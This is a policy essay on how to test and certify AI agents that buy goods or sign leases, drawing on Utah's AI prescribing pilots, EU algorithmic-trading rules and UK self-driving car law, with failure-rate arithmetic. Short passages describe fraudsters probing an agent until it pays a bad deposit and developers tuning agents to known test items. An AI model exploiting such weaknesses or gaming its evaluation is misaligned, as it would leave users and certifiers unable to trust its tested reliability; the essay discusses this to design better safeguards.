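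The permission expires on 5 October 2027 unless the state extends it, and the state can withdraw it at any time for any reason. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the software may also be a medical device that needs federal permission.

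The "Capacity" clause in the state's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company, not the software, to have the expertise and money to run the service responsibly. Another clause stops the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Each prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician, and the company must insure itself or set money aside for claims. Utah tests the software's ability and keeps the physician and the company responsible for its decisions.

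An older Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, covers repeat prescriptions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians would approve every refill for the first 250 patients. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before the software can move on, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards another.

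Agreement with physicians is a convenient standard, but it is only as reliable as the physicians' own judgments. In early Doctronic figures from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agreed on only 90% of cases, a system could hardly reach 95% agreement with both, however good it was.

### Trading algorithms that firms test themselves

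The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016) sets a testing rule for European investment firms that use software to place orders on financial markets. Before a firm first uses a trading algorithm or substantially updates it, the firm must test away from the live system that the algorithm behaves as intended, follows the exchange's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. A person chosen by senior management then authorises the launch.

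Before using an algorithm that has passed, the firm must limit the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of exchanges it uses. The firm must also be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once, which the European Commission calls "kill functionality". The published version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), also has articles on stress testing and an annual self-assessment.

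Firms test their own trading algorithms, and no official examines each one before it trades. The standard is descriptive, with no numerical pass mark, and the firm ordinarily decides when to switch the software off. National regulators supervise the firms but have interpreted the rules differently. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing on areas where their practices had diverged, including testing (ESMA, 2026). According to the law firm Linklaters, ESMA asks in the briefing that firms be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The briefing is not binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out.

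An algorithm can pass these tests and still lose its owner a lot of money, because the tests are designed to protect the market, not the firm's money. A similar test for shopping agents might protect stores from duplicate orders but not protect users whose agents choose badly. The rules also exempt algorithms that only suggest trades, provided that a human carries them out, so European law already accepts human involvement as a substitute for testing.

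### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets a minister authorise a car to drive itself if the car can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road. The minister judges safety with the help of a published statement of principles. The Act requires the government to write those principles so that authorised cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

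That is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The phrase echoes the offence of careless driving, which means driving less well than a competent and careful driver would. The same approach would suit leases, because a careful and competent tenant reads the small print that most tenants skip.

The company that puts the car forward supplies evidence of its safety, and the government decides whether the evidence is good enough. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Authorisation also depends on the company's reputation and finances. The minister can suspend or withdraw authorisation, for example if the car no longer meets the test. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

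Authorisation also changes who answers for mistakes. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, and regulators deal with the company instead. Under an Act of 2018, the car's insurer pays injured people first and can then claim from whoever was at fault. A legislature could attach a similar liability rule to a test for AI agents. The tenant would still be bound to the landlord, but the developer of a certified agent would have to cover the tenant's loss from a serious mistake. Developers would then have to weigh the extra sales from certification against the cost of claims.

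### Mandates, caps and credentials

Other tools limit what an agent may do without testing how well it performs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, relies on signed mandates, short digital documents that record what a user allows. If the user will be away, the mandate states conditions, such as a vacuum cleaner for up to $200 including delivery; if the user is present, it lists the exact goods and price the user has approved. The user's device signs the mandate with a secret key, and the store or bank checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody has changed the mandate since it was signed, for example from $200 to $2,000.

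A mandate would have settled the dispute over the eggs, but it is less useful when someone needs a vacuum cleaner for carpets and the agent buys a $180 one made for hard floors. The order is within the price limit, and the store can detect the problem only if the mandate mentions carpets in a form the store's software can read.

A spending cap is cruder. The bank or wallet refuses any payment above the limit, whatever the agent or the store says. Like the German pocket-money rule, it limits how much a buyer with poor judgment can spend, but it does not limit what an agent can promise.

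South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a more general credential. It would be digitally signed and would identify the agent, link it to a particular user and list what that user allows it to do. The design extends existing standards for logging in and sharing access, such as the one that lets people give an app access to their calendar. A website could then check whether a visitor was an AI agent, whom the agent was acting for and whether that person had permitted the action.

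The same credential could also record the agent's abilities. South and colleagues give the example of a physician's AI agent that can read text but cannot watch video. It logs in to a medical portal under the physician's account and recommends a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested that a human review the video. A rental website could similarly refuse a signature from an agent whose credential showed no test result for leases.

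*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether somebody validly granted its authority. For example, a man with advanced dementia might sign a technically flawless mandate even though he may lack the capacity to grant it. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, with a way to revoke the agent's authority. They are promoting their own architecture, which they acknowledge still needs legislation and testing.

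### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every step. At successively higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, an approver who is needed only for risky steps, and finally an observer who can only watch and stop the agent. The level is a design choice, so a developer can set a very capable agent to a low level.

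Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may work. A certificate for the running example might let an agent buy appliances with the user as an observer but require the user's approval for leases. Such a certificate is more flexible than a pass or fail. A tester could find the right level by giving the agent less and less human help and recording when its mistakes became unacceptable.

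The certificate still requires somebody to decide how many mistakes are unacceptable and how many trials would show that the agent makes fewer.

### From clean trials to a failure rate

Suppose a tester has an agent carry out *n* simulated purchases, each with a different product and user, and it makes no serious mistake. Its true failure rate, *p*, is probably not zero, since it may have been lucky. If the trials are independent, the chance that an agent with failure rate *p* gets through all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester looks for the failure rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

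(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. As a check, the probability that an agent with a 1% failure rate completes 300 trials without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The agent's true failure rate may be well below 1%, but the tester has no evidence of that yet.

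The next step turns the failure rate into money. Assume that each failure loses the full amount:

- For the vacuum cleaner, 1% × $200 = $2 per purchase.
- For the lease, 1% × $24,000 = $240 per lease.

For the lease to have the same expected loss of $2, the failure rate must be no higher than $2 / $24,000, which is 1 in 12,000. The rule of three then requires *n* = 3 / (1/12,000) = 36,000 trials without a failure.

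In general, if *V* is the amount at stake and *L* is the expected loss that the regulator will accept, the number of clean trials is 3*V*/*L*. With *L* fixed at $2, the requirement rises in proportion to the price:

| Amount at stake | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | 30 |
| $200 | 1% | 300 |
| $2,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| $24,000 | 0.0083% | 36,000 |

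This is a numerical sliding scale on which testing and spending limits can replace each other. More trials lower the failure rate that the regulator has to assume, and a cap lowers the amount at stake. An agent that can never commit its user to more than $200 needs only 300 trials without a failure, whatever it is buying.

### Choosing the acceptable loss

The $2 figure is a policy choice, and a regulator could reasonably choose another. Finding a flat takes much longer than buying a vacuum cleaner, so a tenant might accept an expected loss of $50 to avoid weeks of searching, which would reduce the requirement to 1,440 clean trials. Many tenants who get the wrong flat would recover part of the money, for example by finding someone to take over the lease. If the typical loss were two months' rent, or $4,000, keeping the expected loss to $2 would take 6,000 clean trials.

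Other considerations favour a stricter standard. A $24,000 loss to one student does much more harm than a $2 loss to each of 12,000 shoppers, although the total is the same. Some failures also cause harm beyond the price of the contract. A tenant whose agent invents an income figure may lose the flat and be accused of fraud.

An agent that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. With a true failure rate of 1 in 12,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 36,000 trials without a mistake. For a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 340,000. A regulator that found this too harsh could allow one failure and keep the same level of confidence by requiring about 57,000 trials instead of 36,000.

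Utah's numbers look small by this measure. If a given problem never occurs among the first 100 patients, the upper bound on its rate is still about 3%, falling to 0.6% if it never occurs among 500. If physicians disagree with the software in exactly 5 of 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. The requirement of no missed hard stops may be weaker still, because it tests the software only on patients who should trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients should, the software could catch all ten and still have a true miss rate of about a quarter. This uncertainty may be tolerable for acne cream, especially as physicians keep checking afterwards.

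Trials without a failure are impractical as the only test for very rare disasters. Britain has about five road deaths for every billion miles driven, so a self-driving car would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Anyone authorising such cars has to rely partly on simulations, data on less serious incidents and monitoring after launch.

### Trials that are not independent

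The rule of three assumes that each trial gives new information. A developer who needs 36,000 trial leases would probably start with 100 real ones and make 360 variations of each by changing the names, rents and dates. If the agent understands an early-exit clause in one variation, it will probably understand it in all 360. In the extreme case, where the agent handles either all the variations of a lease correctly or none of them, the developer has in effect run only 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%.

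Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of variations in each group and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even if ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 359 × 0.1 = 36.9, so the 36,000 trials are equivalent to about 976 independent ones. The bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.31%, and the expected loss on a lease from $2 to about $74.

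If the agent never fails, the results contain no information about ρ, so the tester has to estimate it from other agents or from earlier versions that did fail. Collecting many more kinds of lease and making fewer variations of each is safer.

### Sellers who look for the weak point

A real fraudster, unlike a scripted landlord in a simulation, can try one listing after another until an agent pays a deposit, then use that listing on everyone else. An agent that fails on one listing in 12,000 is safe from a landlord who posts a single random listing, but not from a fraudster who can easily try 12,000.

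There was a mild version of this difference in Utah. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found potential weaknesses by deliberately attacking the system. The office concluded that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. That is reasonable for refills, where the person typing to the software is usually the patient. It would not reassure a tenant, because a dishonest landlord can attack an agent even when its user is behaving normally.

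A threshold for leases should therefore include a separate test in which paid attackers spend a fixed amount of time or money trying to cheat the agent. The test would measure how much effort the attackers needed to succeed, which cannot be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use. Testers would also need to repeat it as attackers learned new methods, even if the agent had not changed.

### One flaw and many tenants

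Suppose 100,000 people use the same agent to rent flats in a year. At a failure rate of 1 in 12,000, about eight of them would get a bad lease and lose about $200,000 in total, which an insurer or the developer could easily pay.

Now suppose the agent consistently misreads a new clause that appears in 5% of leases. It signs 5,000 bad leases, worth $120 million, before anybody notices. A human letting agent who misread the clause would harm only a few dozen clients. The expected loss per lease doesn't capture this difference, because it can be the same for a low, steady rate of errors as for a small chance of an enormous loss.

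The European trading rules' limits on new algorithms suggest a partial remedy. A regulator could let a newly certified agent sign 100 leases in its first month and 1,000 in its second, with people checking a sample before each increase. This is close to Utah's design. It would limit the damage from flaws that appear quickly, but it might not catch a missing early-exit clause, which may cause no trouble until tenants try to leave.

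### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested. A developer that updates its agent every month and repeats the full lease test each time needs 432,000 clean trials a year. If it never repeats the test, the certificate will soon cover only a version that is no longer in use.

European investment firms must test again after a substantial change, and must record what each change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. For AI agents, it is hard to decide which changes are substantial. A new button on the payment page probably doesn't count, but replacing the underlying model certainly does, even if the new model scores better on average, because it may fail on leases that the old one handled well. A shopping app may rent its model from another company and not learn of every change. The trading rules make a firm fully responsible for software it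 buys from others, and a similar rule would push app developers to insist on notice of changes.

A shorter retest could cover small updates. The tester might run 3,000 trials, mostly on clauses that have caused trouble before, and order the full test only if the results got worse. The tester would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, since a developer could otherwise adjust the agent until it passed on those particular leases.

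### Confirmation, cancellation and insurance

Testing has to be compared with simpler protections, and the cheapest protection is different for the vacuum cleaner and the lease. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

We assume that human confirmation catches 80% of an agent's mistakes and that the user's time is worth $20 an hour. Checking the vacuum cleaner takes five minutes, which costs $1.67. If the agent fails 1% of the time, the check saves 80% of the $2 expected loss, or $1.60, slightly less than it costs. Reading the lease takes an hour and costs $20, but it saves 80% of a $240 expected loss, or $192. Confirmation also reduces the testing needed for the lease, since 7,200 clean trials are then enough to hold the expected loss to $2.

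The 80% is the weak point in this calculation. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order worth $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's systems blocked part of the order, but the trader could dismiss the on-screen warnings without reading them all. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and Nordic share prices fell sharply. ESMA's briefing, which draws on that crash, discusses soft blocks, which a user can override, and hard blocks, which stop the order. A tenant who has approved ten sensible suggestions in a row may read the eleventh no more carefully than the trader read the warnings. An agent could instead ask the tenant a question about each of the three most important terms and refuse to sign until she has answered them.

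Cancellation rights move the cost to the other side. They work well for a vacuum cleaner, which the store can usually sell again. If a tenant could cancel within five days, the landlord of a $2,000-a-month flat would lose about $333 in rent on each cancellation. If one tenant in ten cancelled, that would average $33 per lease, which landlords would probably add to the rent or avoid by refusing AI agents. Tenants would also discover many problems, such as a clause about leaving early, only after the right had expired.

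Insurance spreads the loss without undoing the contract. An insurer has to charge the expected loss plus something for its costs, say 30%. If it has seen only 300 clean trials and assumes the highest failure rate consistent with them, it will charge $312 per lease. After 36,000 clean trials, it could charge $2.60. If each extra trial costs the developer $1, the extra testing costs $35,700 and pays for itself after about 115 leases. Insurers could therefore create demand for testing without any law requiring it. But if a person had to spend ten minutes marking each trial lease, the marking would take 6,000 hours, so the savings depend on reliable automatic marking.

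Insurers would also worry about the 5,000 tenants with the same bad clause. They might cap what they pay for any single flaw, which would leave tenants unprotected when the most people needed help. And a tenant who is compensated still has to find another flat near her work.

For the vacuum cleaner, a $200 cap and the right to return it probably make an official test unnecessary. Whether the lease needs one is harder to decide. An hour of the tenant's attention is a small burden given the sum at stake, so the first safeguard should be the tenant's confirmation before the lease becomes binding. A test is most valuable for tenants who cannot check the lease themselves and for companies that rent too many flats to read every contract.

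### Who should certify

Self-certification works fairly well for trading algorithms because the firm that tests the software usually loses money if it fails, and already answers to a financial regulator. Neither is true of most developers of shopping agents. The user bears the loss from a bad lease, so the developer has less reason to look for faults before launch. The argument for self-certification would be stronger if developers had to compensate users for serious mistakes.

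Developers would also have an incentive to retest an agent until it passes. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test by luck. If its developer can run 20 fresh tests and publish only the best result, that chance rises to about 63%. Whoever certifies agents must know about every attempt, including those the developer abandoned.

In Utah, the company can propose benchmarks, but the state has to approve them, and outside auditors examine records of the software's decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the two physicians who first check each Nolla prescription as independent. Yet ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the company's chief medical adviser is also on the physician team overseeing the pilot. Even an honest physician with a stake in the company may find it easy to agree with borderline prescriptions.

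In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still approving every refill (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). It invited the board to help review the data. Neither the board nor the office that runs the pilots is a neutral judge of how much risk to accept. The board knows more about medicine, but its members belong to a profession that could lose work to the software. The office has a legal mandate to encourage innovation as well as to protect the public.

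For leases, it would make sense for different bodies to set the pass mark and run the test. A public body with representatives of both tenants and landlords could define a serious mistake, set the acceptable loss and keep the secret collection of leases. Accredited laboratories could run the trials. Developers would pay a fee to the public body, which would choose the laboratory, because a laboratory that relied on developers for business would have a reason to be lenient.

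The public body would also have to publish a list of certified versions that a landlord's software could check before accepting a signature, and be able to withdraw a certificate within hours. Withdrawal should stop new leases but leave existing ones in force, so that a landlord who checked a valid certificate does not lose a tenant over a flaw found later.
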